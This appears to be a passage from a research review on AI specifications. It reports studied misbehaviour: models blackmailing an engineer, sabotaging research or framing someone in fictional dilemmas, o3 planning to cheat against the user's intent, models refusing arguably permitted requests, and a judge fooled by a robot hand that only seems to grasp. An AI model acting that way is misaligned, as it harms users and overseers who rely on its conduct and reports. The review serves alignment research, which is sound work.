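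Agents that ask questions can benefit a great deal. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and may question an AI system that plays the client and knows all the requirements. The agent must then write the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, passing every acceptance test on 67% of the tasks. The researchers also varied how much two weaker models could learn about the requirements.

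| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | All requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The 5% and 6% figures understate how well models infer intent, because the tests also depend on details that nobody could guess, such as the exact format of an output. Agents may gain less from asking questions in ordinary use, because these agents were instructed to clarify critical details and the simulated client knew every answer. A real client might never have thought about the question. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, about 30% of the requirements raised after the initial request came up only after the first quarter of the recorded exchange.

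*SWE-Clar* partly supports Sirqueira and Faciroli. Both weaker models scored higher with complete requirements than GPT-6 Astra did when it had to ask, so a good specification can make up for a less capable model. But models that wrote better software also tended to understand the requirements better after asking, and GPT-6 Astra ranked first on both measures. This counts against the idea that capability makes models more dependent on what people write in advance. Li and colleagues compared all three conditions only for the two weaker models, and a direct test would include the strongest models too.

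Developers can train agents to ask clarifying questions more often. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a method that led an agent to ask about 85.6% of vague instructions. The agent correctly judged whether a question was needed in 84% of all cases, which matters because an agent that asks about everything would be tiresome to use. *Asking What Matters* (2026) notes that earlier research gives little guidance on which missing information is most valuable, or on whether users can answer the questions. A user who has never thought about permissions, for example, may not know how to answer a question about them. *Reconsidering Requirements Engineering* (Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues, 2025) concludes that AI tools can help find ambiguous requirements, but that resolving them takes human expertise.

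### Written specifications for AI models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the companies want their models to behave. Both companies use these documents in training, so a fault in the text can become a fault in the model. They are in effect unusually broad requirements documents and can have the same defects as the shop's.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such defects using requests in which good principles conflict. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had AI models write requests that force a choice between the values in each pair. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%,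 with no caveats. A model cannot fully follow that instruction and also fully protect the company from a bad decision.

Twelve models responded to these requests. Another model rated how strongly each response favoured each value on a scale from 0 to 6, and the spread of the ratings measured disagreement. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that models trained on a clear document should behave alike, so disagreement among OpenAI's five models would indicate where the Model Spec was unclear. Three judge models from different companies read the Model Spec and decided by majority whether each response complied with it.

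All five models failed this check in 0.7% of the scenarios where they mostly agreed and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. When five very different responses all fail, there may be no response that the document would allow. But at least one response passed in 90% of the scenarios with the most disagreement. Disagreement therefore helps show where to look for problems in the document, but it often reflects freedom that the document leaves to the models, some of which its writers may have intended.

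The problems that Zhang and colleagues describe match several of van Lamsweerde's defects.

| Defect | Example from the Model Spec study |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | A request could serve research or cause harm. Refusing breaks the principle "assume best intentions", and answering breaks the safety rules. |
| Ambiguity | A parent wants a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge finds nothing false in the result, and another considers the omission a failure of accuracy. |
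| Omission | Every model refuses to explain how to build a gun at home. Some suggest other ways to stay safe and some do not, but all count as equally compliant. |
| Unmeasurability | A judge cannot tell whether a disclaimer makes a sensitive answer acceptable. |

The judges disagreed with one another, which complicates the results. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48% of 5,000 responses, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fault with about 36%. Agreement among the three was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the cases in which all five models "failed" may therefore depend on how the judges read the text.

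Clauses meant to fill gaps can create new disagreements. Under the Model Spec, models should respect the spirit of instructions as well as the letter. In one scenario, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of the refusal, citing this clause, which allows a model to push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet disapproved because another clause lets users have their own material transformed.

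Agreement among models does not prove that their specification is sound or that they follow it. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The refusal fits the Model Spec's accuracy requirement but conflicts with its principle of presenting perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict, the people and algorithms that rank a model's outputs have considerable discretion over which response training rewards. A model can then learn a policy that the company didn't write down and may not have chosen.

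### Training on reasons compared with patching flaws

No company could write a rule for every such conflict, since 3,307 values form about 5.5 million pairs, so what a model learns from the cases in its training has to carry over to other cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines what helps it carry over. The study used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Most of the experiments involved older models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4. A token, the unit in the table below, is a word or part of a word.

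| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind, with explanations | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

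Training on the advice data worked as well as training on 28 times more data from test-like cases, even though the AI in the advice data only talks to a user and never has to resist temptation itself. It also led to better results on a separate automated audit of other kinds of misconduct. Training on test-like cases improved results on the test but not on the separate audits.

Training on each failed test resembles patching a program one exploit at a time. A patch closes the hole it targets, but the plain examples of good behaviour still left a misbehaviour rate of 15% in nearly identical situations. When training on test-like cases does work, the test no longer reveals the wider problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The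 two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original misbehaviour mainly to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat and so did not teach the model how to behave as an agent with tools. They think the model fell back on what it had learned from its early training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Adding descriptions of tools to the safety training made it more varied and substantially reduced misbehaviour, even when the tools had no use in the conversation.

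Written principles helped more directly. Training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. The constitution also shaped the advice data, because a model rewrote each answer to match the relevant passage. The misbehaviour rate was about 1% with this step and 19% without it. Advice on ethical dilemmas therefore did little unless the answers followed the constitution closely, so the quality of the document matters more. If two passages conflict, the model rewriting the answers has to choose between them.

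These experiments tested whether a model would do something plainly wrong, and a model that blackmails an engineer is unlikely to have overlooked an unstated rule against it. The results are therefore encouraging for cases where a model can identify what people want but disregards it. They are weaker evidence about whether such training would help an agent notice a constraint its user forgot to mention.

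### Whether understanding human values makes them easier to specify

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used to tell stories to illustrate the danger of incomplete objectives. In one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be far from it, and a genie throws her out. Nate Soares used the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

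Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic about alignment. He distinguished specifying what people value, in a form that a computer can use, from making an AI pursue it. On his reading, MIRI had expected both to be hard. Yet GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and it usually did what users meant. Developers could soon use such a model's judgments of outcomes as the objective instead of writing out human values. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

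Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting values into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of those values makes them a small target. Another critic said that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it would make a powerful AI safe. A defender of Barnett answered that a stranger lacks context and is too slow to consult about every decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system.

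Much of the exchange concerns what MIRI's researchers believed years earlier. The question for specification is whether a good judge of outcomes would also make a good objective. Barnett seems right that models can make a great deal of unwritten intent explicit. But o3 planned to cheat even though it could tell METR that the plan went against the user's intention, which illustrates the critics' point that a model can recognize intent without acting on it.

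A judge that does well on ordinary cases may also fail when a system is optimised for its approval, as when people approved a grasp that the simulated robot hand only appeared to make. The judges in Zhang and colleagues' study disagreed on 23% to 32% of responses, even though nobody had designed those responses to mislead them. In the discussion of Barnett's post, Vojta Kovarik accepted that current models care about people's preferences, but doubted that this would hold as systems became more powerful and optimised harder.

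Barnett's argument also concerns values that most people share, while many logic flaws depend on what one owner wants. Even a model that understood human values very well would have to ask issuer F whether it had overlooked or accepted the gap in its cashback rules.
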